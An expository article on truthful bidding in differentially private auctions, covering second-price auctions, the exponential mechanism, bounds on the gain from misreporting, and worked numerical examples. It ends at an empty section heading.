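# Truthful Reporting in Differentially Private Auctions

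## Auctions, truthful bidding and differential privacy

In an auction, a seller asks several buyers what they would pay for an item and applies fixed rules to their answers. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change the published result of a computation. According to NIST, the US standards agency, large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have used it successfully in data analytics. It is relevant to auctions because bids are sensitive data. A firm's bid can show competitors how good its technology is or how much it can afford, so the firm doesn't want the result of the sale to reveal its bid. The seller needs honest bids, because false ones may lead to the item going to the wrong buyer.

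Formally, an auction is a pair of functions that take the buyers' reports as input (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *Differentially Private Diffusion Auction*). The allocation rule determines who gets the item, and the payment rule determines what each buyer pays. A buyer's value is the most they would pay for the item, and only they know it. Their report is what they tell the auctioneer, for now just a bid, and it may differ from their value. A winner's payoff is their value minus their payment, and a loser who pays nothing has a payoff of zero.

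### Three bids in a second-price auction

In a sealed-bid second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. *Why Are Vickrey Auctions Rare?* (Rothkopf, Teisberg and Kahn, 1990) credits the economist William Vickrey with showing in 1961 that buyers in such an auction do best to bid their true values. Pure versions are uncommon outside stamp collecting, but eBay runs a similar auction in which the winner pays slightly more than the second-highest bid, according to Scientific American's *How Honesty Won This Economist a Nobel Prize*.

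Nakamura and Okamoto (2026), in *Protecting Losers Undermines Auction Credibility*, use an example with three bidders, here called Ada, Ben and Cal, whose values are 100, 10 and 1. If all three bid their values, Ada wins, pays 10 and has a payoff of 90. Lying would not help her, because any bid above 10 still wins at a price of 10, which is set by Ben's bid, and any bid below 10 loses the item and her payoff. Ben loses and has a payoff of zero. To win, he would have to bid more than 100 and pay 100 for something worth 10 to him, a loss of 90. Cal would lose 99 the same way.

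The lecture notes in Brown University's *Second-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2025) give the general proof, which has two cases. Let v be a buyer's value and p the highest bid among the others. If v is at least p, the best available payoff is v − p, and bidding v achieves it. If v is below p, winning means a loss, so the best available payoff is zero, and bidding v achieves that too. Lecture slides by Borodin and Boutilier explain that this works because a buyer's bid affects whether the buyer wins but not the price the buyer pays. Under a first-price rule, winners pay their own bids, so honest bidding is no longer the best strategy. If Ada bid honestly, she would pay 100 and gain nothing, while a bid of 11 would leave her 89 better off.

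The second-price auction is truthful, or incentive compatible, because reporting the true value maximises a buyer's payoff whatever the others report. It is also individually rational, meaning that a truthful buyer does not lose by taking part. Finally, it maximises social welfare, the sum of everyone's value for the chosen outcome. Payments cancel out in that sum because the seller receives what the buyer pays. Welfare is 100 when Ada wins, of which she keeps 90 and the seller gets 10, whereas it would have been 1 if Cal had won.

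### What the price gives away

Suppose the auctioneer now announces that Ada won at a price of 10. Everyone who hears this learns that Ada bid at least 10 and that the higher of the two losing bids was exactly 10. Outsiders may not know which loser bid 10, but Cal, who bid 1, knows it was Ben, and so does anyone else who has found out Cal's bid. Telling only the winner the price helps only in part because, as Gao and Tang (2025) point out in *Private From Whom?*, the winner still learns the second-highest value from it.

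Bidders have commercial reasons not to reveal their true values. Gao and Tang cite an observation by Rothkopf and colleagues that a firm that wins a coal lease must then bargain with equipment suppliers and railroads, which would profit from knowing how much the firm can concede. Gao and Tang also cite a New Zealand spectrum auction that exposed a large gap between what the winner would have paid and what it did pay, for which the public criticised the government. The two-case proof above leaves out these effects because it counts only the payoff from the sale itself. Rothkopf and colleagues considered bidders' reluctance to reveal their true values an important reason why sealed second-price auctions were so rare.

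Differential privacy protects bids from people who see the result, but not from the auctioneer, who collects the bids and is assumed to be trustworthy in the standard model. Hiding bids from the seller is a separate problem. Nakamura and Okamoto describe a seller who starts at the top of the price range and asks each bidder whether their value is at least that high, then lowers the threshold step by step. This seller never finds out how low Cal's value is. But she learns that Ada's value is 100 before she learns that the price should be 10, and she can charge Ada 100 without Ada noticing, because the price would be 100 if a rival's value were also 100.

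### The definition of differential privacy

Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, introduced the definition in 2006 under the name ε-indistinguishability. Call two sets of reports adjacent if they differ in one buyer's report. A randomised auction M is ε-differentially private if, for every pair of adjacent sets b and b′ and every collection S of possible results,

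Pr[M(b) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(b′) ∈ S].

The condition also holds with b and b′ exchanged, so changing one buyer's report cannot raise or lower the probability of any result by more than a factor of e^ε. At ε = 0, no buyer's report has any effect. Larger values permit more influence and therefore more leakage, and Dwork and colleagues treat the choice of ε as a policy decision.

Privacy papers usually call adjacent data "neighbouring". Pai and Roth (2018), in *Privacy and Mechanism Design*, call two lists of buyers' private information neighbours when they differ in a single entry. In work on auctions in social networks, a buyer's neighbours are the contacts whom the buyer could invite to the sale. Here "neighbour" always has the social meaning. Some privacy papers define a one-person change as adding or removing a person, while others define it as replacing one person's entry with another. The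 second definition suits an auction with a fixed set of buyers. Replacing an entry amounts to one removal and one addition, so a guarantee of ε for adding or removing a person implies a guarantee of 2ε for replacing an entry.

The parameter ε limits how much a rival can learn about a bid from an auction's result. Suppose a rival knows every bid except Ben's and thinks Ben is equally likely to have bid 10 or 2. After seeing the result, the rival updates by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds by the ratio of the result's probabilities under the two bids. Differential privacy caps that ratio at e^ε, so even odds can become at most e^ε to 1. More generally, a belief of p can rise to at most p / (p + (1 − p)e^−ε). Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025) prove in *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* that a mechanism is ε-differentially private exactly when such bounds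 limit how far the belief of any observer who knows all the other bids can rise or fall.

| ε | e^ε | A result with a 10% chance under one report has, under another, a chance of | A 50% belief can rise to | A 10% belief can rise to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 9.0% to 11.1% | 52.5% | 10.9% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 3.7% to 27.2% | 73.1% | 23.2% |
| 3 | 20.09 | 0.5% to 95.5% | 95.3% | 69.1% |

The belief figures for ε = 0.1 and 1 match those in Nissim, Steinke and colleagues (2018), in *Differential Privacy*, a primer for non-specialists. Those for 3 follow from the formula. At 0.1 the rival learns almost nothing about Ben, while at 1 the rival may be able to make a fair guess. At 3 the guarantee is weak, because in the worst case an observer who thought something 18% likely could end up 82% sure of it. Nissim and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, an ε between about 1/1000 and 1.

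These figures are upper bounds that assume an attacker already knows every other bid, so a given auction may leak much less. But the bounds add up when an auctioneer makes more than one announcement. If the auctioneer publishes the winner with a guarantee of ε = 0.5 and the price with another of ε = 0.5, the two announcements together have a guarantee of ε = 1.

Differential privacy limits the extra information that comes from a company's own bid, but it does not try to prevent inferences that could be made without that bid. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, give the example of a study which finds that smoking causes cancer. An insurer who knows that a customer smokes will revise its view of that customer, whether or not the customer took part in the study. Similarly, if a coal lease sells for a surprisingly high price, a railroad may conclude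 that coal is worth more this year and raise its estimate for every coal company, including those that never bid.

### Why the result must be random

The second-price auction fails this definition at every ε. With bids of 100, 10 and 1, the result "Ada wins at 10" has probability 1. If Ben bids 9 instead, the price is 9 and the same result has probability 0. The definition requires 1 ≤ e^ε × 0, which no ε satisfies. The auction would still fail if the price were hidden, because changing one bid can also change the winner. If Ada bids 5 instead of 100, Ben wins.

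Dwork and Roth show that a deterministic rule can be differentially private only if it ignores its input, as an auction does if it always gives the item to Ada for free. Suppose two sets of reports lead to different results. If the first set is turned into the second by changing one buyer's report at a time, the result must change at some step. The sets before and after that step are adjacent, yet they give different results with certainty. An observer who has narrowed the bids down to those two sets therefore learns the remaining bid exactly.

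So the auctioneer has to pick the result at random, with some chance of results nobody would choose. Consider any private auction that treats buyers alike, so that swapping two buyers' bids swaps their chances of winning. Swapping Ada's bid of 100 with Cal's bid of 1 changes two reports, and each change can move a probability by a factor of at most e^ε. Cal's chance of winning with the bid of 1 is therefore at least e^−2ε times Ada's chance with the bid of 100, and the same holds for Ben. Since the three chances cannot sum to more than 1, Ada's is at most 1 / (1 + 2e^−2ε), which is 38% at ε = 0.1, 79% at ε = 1 and 99.5% at ε = 3. Expected social welfare is 100 in the second-price auction, but in any such private auction it is at most about 41 at ε = 0.1 and about 80 at ε = 1.

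### Truthfulness on average

When the result is random, truthfulness and individual rationality are defined using expected payoffs. A buyer with value v has expected payoff v·x(b) − p(b), where x(b) is the buyer's probability of winning when the reports are b, and p(b) is the buyer's expected payment. The auction is truthful in expectation if, for every value v and every set of reports by the others, a buyer with value v gets at least as high an expected payoff from reporting v as from any other report. It is individually rational in expectation if a truthful buyer's expected payoff is never negative.

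Both definitions suit buyers who are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average payoff. Jia and colleagues make this substantial assumption explicitly, as does Roth (2014) in the lecture notes *Intro to Differential Privacy for Game Theorists, and Digital Goods Auctions*. Suppose Ada has a 10% chance of winning an item worth 100 to her. One auctioneer charges her 5 whether or not she wins, and another charges her 50 only if she wins. Her expected payoff is 5 in both cases, so a risk-neutral Ada is indifferent. But under the first scheme she has a 90% chance of paying 5 and getting nothing, so a more cautious buyer might stay away. Truthfulness on average is also a weaker guarantee than that of the second-price auction, where a buyer who sees all the bids afterwards never regrets having been honest. A buyer in a lottery may well regret it after seeing the result of the draw.

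Adding a lottery to the second-price rule does not make an auction both private and truthful. If the lottery picks Cal and he must pay the highest rival bid, he pays 100 for something worth 1 to him, and the price still reveals another buyer's exact bid. The allocation and payment rules both need redesigning. In *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2007), McSherry and Talwar addressed the allocation rule with the exponential mechanism, which draws the result at random and makes better results more likely. They observed that participants with little influence on an outcome also have little to gain by lying. This can still leave some incentive to lie, whereas the second-price auction leaves none. Can an auction hide each buyer's report and still give buyers no reason to lie?

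## The exponential mechanism and its limit on the gain from lying

An auctioneer who uses the exponential mechanism needs a score function, which gives every possible outcome a number. A higher score means a better outcome. In a sale of one item, the score of "Ada wins" could be the value Ada reported. In a sale with one price for everybody, the score of a price could be the revenue it would raise. Without any concern for privacy, the auctioneer would pick the outcome with the highest score. Under McSherry and Talwar's rule she draws an outcome at random instead, and the chance of outcome r when the reports are b is

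Pr[r] = exp(ε × q(b, r) / 2Δ) ÷ (the sum of exp(ε × q(b, s) / 2Δ) over all outcomes s).

The score of outcome r given the reports b is q(b, r), and the sensitivity Δ is the most that one buyer's report can change any outcome's score. Each outcome r has weight exp(ε × q(b, r) / (2Δ)), and its probability is its share of the total weight. If one outcome scores 2Δ/ε more than another, it is e (about 2.72) times as likely. At ε = 0 all outcomes are equally likely, and at very large ε the auctioneer almost always draws the highest-scoring one.

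McSherry and Talwar wrote the weight as exp(ε × score), which gives a privacy guarantee of 2εΔ. Pai and Roth divide the exponent by 2Δ, so the guarantee is ε.

### One item and two buyers

Suppose Ada and Ben are now the only bidders for one item, which is worth 0.6 to Ada and 0.5 to Ben on a scale from 0 to 1, and both bid truthfully. The two outcomes are "Ada wins" and "Ben wins", and the score of each is the winner's reported value. The sensitivity is 1, because changing a bid from 0 to 1 changes a score by 1.

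Let ε = 2. Then ε/(2Δ) = 1, and the weights are e^0.6 = 1.822 for Ada and e^0.5 = 1.649 for Ben. Ada wins with probability 0.525 and Ben with probability 0.475, so expected social welfare is 0.525 × 0.6 + 0.475 × 0.5, or about 0.5525. A coin toss would give 0.55 and a second-price auction 0.6. The mechanism therefore does barely better than a coin toss, even though an ε of 2 is a fairly loose privacy setting. The draw determines only who wins, and the auctioneer still has to decide what the winner pays.

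### Why the draw is private

If one buyer changes their report, every score moves by at most Δ, so every weight changes by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), up or down. The same limit applies to the total weight, since it is the sum of these weights. In the worst case, an outcome's weight rises by this factor while the total falls by it, so the outcome's chance rises by a factor of e^(ε/2) × e^(ε/2) = e^ε. This is the limit in the definition of ε-differential privacy. Adding up the chances of individual outcomes gives the same limit for any set of outcomes.

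The proof works because the exponential function turns a bounded additive change in the score into a bounded multiplicative change in the weight. If the auctioneer instead drew the winner with probability proportional to the bids, a buyer who bid 0 would never win but would sometimes win by bidding 0.01. For any finite ε, ε-differential privacy does not allow a probability to change from zero to a positive number.

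Dwork and Roth point out that, for the same reason, the list of possible outcomes must not depend on the bids. If the auctioneer chose among the prices that buyers had bid, a price of 0.37 could come up only if somebody had bid 0.37.

Dwork and Roth explain the 2 in the formula by splitting ε into halves, one to cover the change in an outcome's own weight and the other to cover the change in the total. The second half is necessary only if one buyer's report can raise some scores and lower others. In the sale to Ada and Ben, a higher bid from Ada raises the score of "Ada wins" and leaves the score of "Ben wins" unchanged. Her weight and the total each rise by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), so neither buyer's chance can change by more than that factor. The sale therefore has a guarantee of ε/2, which is 1 here rather than 2. With only two buyers, the worst case is a smaller factor, (1 + e)/2,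 or about 1.86. It approaches e as the number of buyers grows.

### How good the drawn outcome is

Pai and Roth state the accuracy bound in this form. With probability at least 1 − β, the score of the drawn outcome is at least

(best score) − (2Δ/ε) × ln(number of outcomes / β).

To see why, call an outcome bad if its score is c or lower. Each bad outcome has a weight of at most exp(εc/2Δ), so with N outcomes in all, the bad ones have a combined weight of at most N × exp(εc/2Δ). The total weight is at least that of the best outcome, exp(ε × best score / 2Δ). The chance of drawing a bad outcome is therefore at most N × exp(−ε × (best score − c) / 2Δ). Setting this equal to β and solving for c gives the bound.

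The bound on how far a draw falls below the best score grows only logarithmically with the number of outcomes, so the auctioneer can consider many outcomes. With Δ = 1, ε = 1 and 100 outcomes, at least 99% of draws come within 18.4 of the best score. With 10,000 outcomes, they come within 27.6.

The bound is useless for Ada and Ben because, at ε = 2 and β = 0.05, it allows a shortfall of 3.7 even though no score exceeds 1. It becomes useful when the best score is many times larger than Δ, which happens when many buyers each contribute a little to that score. This doesn't happen in a single-item auction, where the winner's report alone determines the score.

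### The cap on what a lie can gain

The argument that connects privacy to truthfulness takes only a few lines. Suppose a buyer's payoff depends on the outcome and always lies between 0 and 1. Let U be the buyer's expected payoff from an honest report and U′ the expected payoff from some lie, with everyone else's reports held fixed. Each is a sum, over all outcomes, of the outcome's chance times the payoff it brings. The two sets of reports are adjacent, so no outcome is more than e^ε times as likely after the lie as after the honest report. Since payoffs are never negative, the same factor limits the whole sum:

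U′ ≤ e^ε × U.

The gain from the lie is U′ − U, which is at most (e^ε − 1) × U. Since U is at most 1, the gain is at most e^ε − 1, which is McSherry and Talwar's theorem. Roth applies the inequality in the other direction, U ≥ e^−ε × U′, and gets a slightly tighter cap of 1 − e^−ε, which is never more than ε.

| ε | Cap e^ε − 1 | Cap 1 − e^−ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0101 | 0.0100 |
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.095 |
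| 0.5 | 0.649 | 0.393 |
| 1 | 1.718 | 0.632 |
| 2 | 6.389 | 0.865 |

The caps are fractions of the largest possible payoff. If a buyer could make at most £1 million from a sale, at ε = 0.01 no lie would raise the expected payoff by more than about £10,000. An auction with such a cap is approximately truthful. Once ε is above 0.69, McSherry and Talwar's cap is larger than 1 and has no effect, because a payoff between 0 and 1 can't rise by more than 1.

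The cap does not constrain Ada's gain from lying. Suppose the winner pays nothing, so that her payoff is 0.6 if she wins and 0 if she loses. Her expected payoff from reporting honestly is 0.525 × 0.6 = 0.315. With the sharper guarantee of ε/2 = 1, the cap on her gain is 0.6 × 0.632 = 0.38, but even a lie that made her certain to win would add only 0.6 − 0.315 = 0.285.

The proof holds for any payoff function with values between 0 and 1, even one the auctioneer doesn't know. The payoff can include consequences that come long after the sale, provided they depend on the buyer's report only through the published outcome. If a firm expects railroads to raise their rates once they see who won a coal lease, it can count that loss in its payoff, and the cap still applies. Roth also shows the converse, that a mechanism is ε-differentially private if U′ ≤ e^ε × U holds for every non-negative payoff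 function and every change of one report.

Roth warns that the multiplicative inequality can fail when payoffs can be negative, because an expected payoff of exactly zero could become positive, and multiplying zero by any factor still gives zero. A weaker cap on the gain still holds. If payoffs range from −1 to 1, adding 1 to all of them gives a range from 0 to 2, and the cap becomes 2 × (1 − e^−ε).

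### Groups of liars and repeated auctions

An exactly truthful auction can be easy for a group to manipulate, even though no bidder can gain by lying alone. In the second-price auction with values of 100, 10 and 1, Ada pays 10 because Ben bids 10. If Ben agrees to bid 0, she pays 1, and the two can share the 9 she saves.

Private auctions limit collusion automatically. Each changed report can change an outcome's probability by a factor of at most e^ε, so t buyers who coordinate their reports can change it by a factor of at most e^(tε). McSherry and Talwar use this to show that the group can multiply its total expected payoff by at most e^(tε). Side payments between members don't affect this bound because they cancel out in the total. The protection weakens as the group grows. At ε = 0.01, ten colluders can raise their total expected payoff by at most 10.5%, but a hundred could in principle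 multiply it by 2.72.

Repeated auctions can also give buyers a reason to lie. A seller who sees Ada bid 100 in this month's second-price auction might set a minimum price of 90 next month. Ada would then have a reason to bid less now, even though each auction is truthful on its own. If the auctions are private, a report also has a limited effect on everything that follows. Privacy parameters add up across auctions, as they do across announcements, so ten auctions with ε = 0.01 each have a combined guarantee of ε = 0.1. A buyer who lies in all ten can raise their total expected payoff by at most 10.5%.

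Adding the ε values can overstate the leakage from a long series of auctions. Dwork and Roth prove a tighter result for a slightly weaker kind of privacy, in which a probability may exceed the e^ε limit by a tiny amount δ. For 100 auctions with ε = 0.01 each, addition gives a combined ε of 1, while their formula gives about 0.54 if δ is one in a million.

### Selling copies at a price drawn at random

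McSherry and Talwar's main application was the digital-goods auction, in which a seller can make any number of copies at no cost, as with software or music files. Each of n buyers wants one copy and values it between 0 and 1. The seller could maximise social welfare simply by giving everyone a free copy, so the aim is revenue. At a price p, revenue is p times the number of buyers whose value is at least p. The benchmark is the revenue from the best single price, chosen with full knowledge of the values.

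If the seller asks buyers for their values and charges the price that would raise the most revenue, a buyer can gain by lying. In a variant of an example in Dwork and Roth, two buyers value a pumpkin at $1.00 each and a third values it at $3.01. The best price is $3.01, which raises $3.01, while a price of $1.00 raises $3.00. If the third buyer bids $2.99 instead, the best price drops to $1.00 and that buyer is $2.01 better off. Adding random noise to the best price, the way statisticians often protect a published average, would limit this kind of manipulation but could leave the seller with no revenue, since nobody buys at $3.02.

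The exponential mechanism avoids the problem by scoring each price on the revenue it would raise, so a price of $3.02 scores zero and is unlikely to come up. The seller fixes a list of prices before seeing any bids, for example every multiple of 1/n up to 1. She collects the bids, works out the revenue at each price on the list, and draws one price with the exponential mechanism. Every buyer who bid at least that price pays it and gets a copy, and the others pay nothing and get nothing. The sensitivity is 1, because one bid adds or removes at most one sale at any price, and no price is above 1. Raising a bid never lowers the revenue at any price, so the guarantee is again ε/2. The guarantee covers the price but not the list of people who bought, since anyone on that list must have bid at least the price.

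The seller may lose revenue because the best price falls between two prices on the list. Rounding down to the lower one loses at most 1/n per buyer, or 1 in total. The mechanism may also draw a price other than the best one on the list. By McSherry and Talwar's accuracy bound, the resulting loss is at most (2/ε) × ln(n/β) with probability at least 1 − β. The total loss is of order (log n)/ε.

Balcan, Blum, Hartline and Mansour designed an exactly truthful auction for the same problem in *Mechanism Design via Machine Learning* (2005). It uses random sampling, in which some buyers' bids set the price for others, so no buyer's bid affects the price they face. Its revenue falls short of the best fixed price's by order √n. Roth describes the exponential mechanism's smaller loss as an exponential improvement, which the seller obtains by giving up exact truthfulness.

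| Number of buyers | √n | Loss limit for a random price, ε = 1 | Loss limit for a random price, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 29 | 277 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 38 | 369 |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 47 | 462 |

Each of the last two columns gives the sum of both losses at β = 0.01. The √n column shows only how fast the loss grows, because the bound for the sampling auction leaves out a constant factor. Still, the advantage of the random price depends on the number of buyers. With 10,000 buyers and a strict ε of 0.1, the private auction's bound is not obviously better, but with 100 million buyers it is far better.

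A seller can also lower ε as the number of buyers, n, grows. Dwork and Roth suggest ε = 1/log n, which makes the gain from lying shrink towards zero while the revenue loss grows only like (log n)². Suppose a million buyers have values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best price is 0.5, at which half of them buy and revenue is 250,000. With ε = 1/ln n, or about 0.072, the seller loses at most about 510 of that revenue in 99% of draws, and no buyer can gain more than 0.07 by lying.

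McSherry and Talwar extend the auction to buyers who want several copies, provided none would spend more than 1 at any price. They also let the seller divide the market by attributes such as age or income and charge each group its own price. An outcome is then a division of the market with a price for each group. There are far more of these outcomes, but the loss again grows only with the logarithm of their number.

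### If every report is nearly as good as the truth

The proof of this limit doesn't depend on either report being honest, so the same limit of e^ε − 1 applies to the gain from telling the truth instead of lying. At ε = 0.01, a buyer could bid at random and lose at most about 1% of the largest possible payoff. Pai and Roth trace this objection to *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz, 2010).

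The objection matters to the seller because the accuracy bound compares the drawn outcome with the reported values. Each lie has little effect on the result, but thousands together can have a large one. Buyers have no reason to report accurately if lying is slightly profitable or makes no difference to them.

Roth replies that the objection doesn't apply to the digital-goods auction, because drawing a price privately is only its first step. Each buyer's own bid then decides whether that buyer gets a copy at that price. An honest bidder buys if the copy is worth at least the price to them and otherwise pays nothing, which is the best outcome at any given price. A lie can change the probability of each price by a factor of at most e^ε, and it can make the buyer's decision at a given price worse but never better. The gain from lying is therefore still at most 1 − e^−ε, but the loss can be much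 larger. A buyer with a value of 0.5 who bids 0.9 loses 0.3 if the price is 0.8. If the same buyer bids 0.2 and the price is 0.3, the buyer misses out on a gain of 0.2. The size of ε doesn't limit these losses, because the privacy guarantee covers the price and not the buyer's own purchase.

An example from Nissim and colleagues shows that the reply depends on bids being binding. The seller can charge 0.5 or 1, and each buyer's value is either 0.5 + μ or 1 + μ, where μ is small. Buyers announce their values, the seller draws a price with the exponential mechanism, and then each buyer can buy or not, whatever they announced. Announcing the low value makes the low price more likely and carries no penalty, so it is every buyer's best choice, even for those with the high value.

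If 100 buyers all have the high value, ε = 0.1, and everyone is honest, the price is 1 in 92% of draws and average revenue is 0.96 per buyer. If they all announce the low value instead, the price is 0.5 in 92% of draws and average revenue falls to 0.54. But when the other 99 are honest, one buyer's lie raises the chance of the low price only from 7.6% to 7.9%, which is worth about 0.002 to that buyer. The auction is therefore approximately truthful, yet the seller still loses almost half of her revenue if every buyer lies.

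If bids are binding, a buyer who announces the low value cannot buy when the price is 1, and so loses the margin μ in about 92% of draws. In this example, lying is profitable only if μ is less than about 0.0019. Binding bids therefore deter buyers whose values are well above the likely price, but buyers whose values are only just above it still gain by understating them. The harm depends on how many such buyers there are, which the cap on individual gains does not determine.

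Nissim and colleagues also object that McSherry and Talwar offer no method for choosing ε. A smaller ε reduces the gain from lying but makes a poor outcome more likely, and the two bounds are in different units because one limits the buyer's gain and the other limits the seller's loss. Letting ε shrink as the market grows solves this problem for very large markets, but not for a sale with twenty bidders.

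Roth's reply doesn't work in this form for a single item. If the auctioneer drew a price privately and offered the item to everyone who had bid at least that much, several buyers might accept, but only one could have it. In the sale to Ada and Ben, the reports directly affect the chances of winning, and because the item is free, nothing penalises an exaggerated bid. The auctioneer can penalise exaggeration by charging for the item, and *The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare* (2012) shows how to choose payments that make honest reports exactly optimal.

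## How buyers gain by misstating their values

The actual gain from lying could be much smaller than the cap, or even zero. Buyers can gain by lying in the sale to Ada and Ben, where the item is worth 0.6 to Ada and 0.5 to Ben, ε is 2, and each buyer's weight in the draw is e raised to the power of their bid. What the winner pays determines how much each buyer can gain and whether they gain by overbidding or underbidding.

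### The winner pays nothing

When the item is free, Ada's expected payoff is 0.6 times her chance of winning. If she bids honestly, her chance is 0.525 and her expected payoff is 0.315. If she bids 1, the top of the scale, her weight rises from 1.822 to 2.718 while Ben's stays at 1.649. Her chance rises to 0.622 and her expected payoff to 0.373, a gain of nearly a fifth.

A higher bid always improves a buyer's chance of winning, and the winner pays nothing, so Ada does best to bid 1 whatever Ben does. The same is true of Ben and anyone else who wants the item. If both bid 1, each is equally likely to win. Ada's payoff is then 0.300, less than if both had bid honestly, while Ben's rises from 0.238 to 0.250.

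Social welfare falls only slightly, from 0.5525 to 0.55, because the two values are so close. Suppose instead that a very large number of buyers have values spread evenly between 0 and 1. At ε = 2, if they all bid honestly, the winner values the item at 0.58 on average. If they all bid 1, that average drops to 0.50, the same as if the winner were picked at random.

### The winner pays their own bid

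Charging winners their own bids removes the reason to exaggerate but creates a strong reason to understate. If Ada bids her true value of 0.6, she pays 0.6 when she wins, so her expected payoff is zero. If she bids 0, she still wins with probability 1 / (1 + 1.649), or 0.378, and pays nothing, so her expected payoff is 0.227.

No bid between 0 and 0.6 does better than a bid of 0. Raising her bid from 0 to 0.1, for example, increases her chance of winning from 37.8% to 40.1% but cuts her profit from winning from 0.6 to 0.5, so her expected profit falls from 0.227 to 0.201.

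This holds for every buyer and every set of rival bids as long as ε is at most 2. Let x be the chance of winning for a buyer with value v who bids b. Under the exponential mechanism, x rises with the bid at the rate (ε/2) × x × (1 − x). Each extra unit of chance is worth v − b, the profit from winning. A slightly higher bid therefore has

- a benefit of (v − b) × (ε/2) × x × (1 − x) per unit of extra bid, and
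- a cost of x per unit of extra bid, because the buyer pays the extra amount whenever they win.

The benefit divided by the cost is (v − b) × (ε/2) × (1 − x). The profit v − b cannot exceed 1 on this scale, ε/2 is at most 1 by assumption, and 1 − x is always below 1 because every rival has some chance of winning. The ratio is therefore below 1, so raising a bid always costs the buyer more than it brings in. All buyers bid 0 whatever their values, and the auction becomes a lottery with equal chances and no revenue. Nothing about the buyers' values can be learned from its result.

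In an ordinary first-price auction, Ada would have to bid at least 0.5 to be sure of beating Ben. The random draw weakens that competition, because a buyer who bids 0 still wins quite often. A minimum bid doesn't restore it, since by the same calculation every buyer who can afford the minimum bids exactly that. A much larger ε would restore it. If Ben bids 0, Ada has a reason to bid more once ε exceeds 4/0.6, or about 6.7, and if she has a great many rivals, the threshold falls to about 3.3. Both values are far too large for differential privacy to offer meaningful protection.

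### The winner pays the other bid

Suppose the auctioneer charges the winner the other bid, as in a second-price auction, but still draws the winner at random. If Ada wins, she pays 0.5 and makes a profit of 0.1, so her expected payoff from an honest bid is 0.052. Bidding 1 makes her more likely to win and raises her expected payoff to 0.062.

If Ben wins, he pays 0.6 for an item worth 0.5 to him. In an ordinary second-price auction he would never win at that price, but here he wins 47.5% of the time and has an expected loss of 0.047. Bidding 0 reduces that loss to 0.035, and he can avoid it only by not taking part. The sale is therefore not individually rational, and if Ben stays out, Ada gets the item for free.

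With two buyers, a buyer's best bid is 1 if their value is above the rival's bid and 0 if it is below. Choosing between these takes only a little information about the rival. Even if Ada knew nothing about Ben and considered every bid from 0 to 1 equally likely, her best bid would be 1.

### The gains compared with the cap

The following table shows Ada's gain from her most profitable lie when Ben is honest. The cap uses the sharper guarantee of ε/2 and a largest possible payoff of 0.6.

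| ε | Cap on Ada's gain | Gain if the item is free | Gain if she pays Ben's bid | Gain if she pays her own bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.029 | 0.003 | 0.0005 | 0.296 |
| 1 | 0.236 | 0.030 | 0.005 | 0.263 |
| 2 | 0.379 | 0.058 | 0.010 | 0.227 |

When Ada pays nothing or pays Ben's bid, her gain is well below the cap and shrinks along with ε. When she pays her own bid, her gain exceeds the cap at ε = 0.1 and ε = 1, and it grows as privacy gets stricter. This doesn't contradict McSherry and Talwar's theorem, which covers payoffs that depend on a buyer's report only through the privately drawn outcome, because here Ada's report also sets her price directly. Privacy makes underbidding safer because, at a small ε, a lower bid barely reduces her chance of winning and still saves her the whole price.

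An auction can avoid this problem without being exactly truthful. Lubin and Parkes (2012) note in *Approximate Strategyproofness* that neither the auctions for advertisements next to search results nor the uniform-price auctions for US Treasury debt are exactly truthful. In both, however, a buyer's payment depends on other people's bids and not on their own, which improves the incentives. In a random draw, charging the winner the rival's bid keeps the gain from misstating a value small but leaves buyers like Ben with a loss. Charging nothing or the buyer's own bid also fails. The payment that works, constructed in *The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare*, depends on the whole curve of winning chances.

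Lubin and Parkes also survey ways to measure how open an auction is to manipulation, and these can give very different results for the same sale. One measure is the largest gain a buyer can get from lying, over all possible values of all the buyers. For the free item with two buyers and ε = 2, this is about 0.062, or a tenth of the general cap of 0.632, and it occurs when a buyer with a value of 0.5 faces a rival who bids about 0.75. Another measure counts the combinations of values at which some buyer could profit from lying. The free sale scores about as badly as possible on this measure, because anyone whose value lies strictly between 0 and 1 gains by exaggerating.

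They also describe a measure of how quickly the gain grows as a buyer moves away from the truth. This measure suits buyers who adjust their bids in small steps. Ada gains about 0.0015 by raising her bid by 0.01 if the item is free, and about 0.005 by lowering it by 0.01 if she pays her own bid.

### Lowering a posted price

Binding bids protect the digital-goods auction better against lying, but a buyer can still profit from a lie. Suppose the seller can charge 0.5 or 1, two buyers have values of 1 and 0.5, and ε is 1. If both buyers are honest, the seller raises 1 at either price, by selling two copies at 0.5 or one copy at 1. The two prices therefore have equal scores, and each has a 50% chance of being chosen. The buyer who values a copy at 1 makes 0.5 at the low price and nothing at the high one, for an expected payoff of 0.25.

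Suppose that buyer now bids 0.5. A price of 0.5 still raises revenue of 1, but a price of 1 raises nothing. The weights are e^0.5 and 1, so the lower price has a 62.2% chance of being chosen and the buyer's expected payoff rises to 0.311. Making bids binding doesn't deter the lie, because a buyer who values a copy at 1 gains nothing by buying it for 1.

The gain of 0.061 is less than a third of the cap, which is 0.197 for a buyer who can make at most 0.5. But the seller's expected revenue falls from 1 to 0.622, so she loses about six times as much as the buyer gains. Part of what she loses goes to nobody, because neither buyer can buy when the price is 1.

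A bigger market doesn't necessarily reduce the gain. With 1,000 buyers, half with a value of 1 and half with a value of 0.5, both prices would raise 500. One lie again lowers the revenue at the high price by 1, and the liar again gains 0.061. The gain from a single lie depends on how close the two prices are in revenue. If 520 of the 1,000 buyers have the high value, the high price raises 520 and the low price 500, and a single lie gains the liar only 0.000015. But if 40 of the 520 bid 0.5, the high price raises only 480, and the auction almost certainly chooses the low price. Every high-value buyer then gains nearly 0.5, including the 480 who told the truth.

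### A lie that is best whatever the others do

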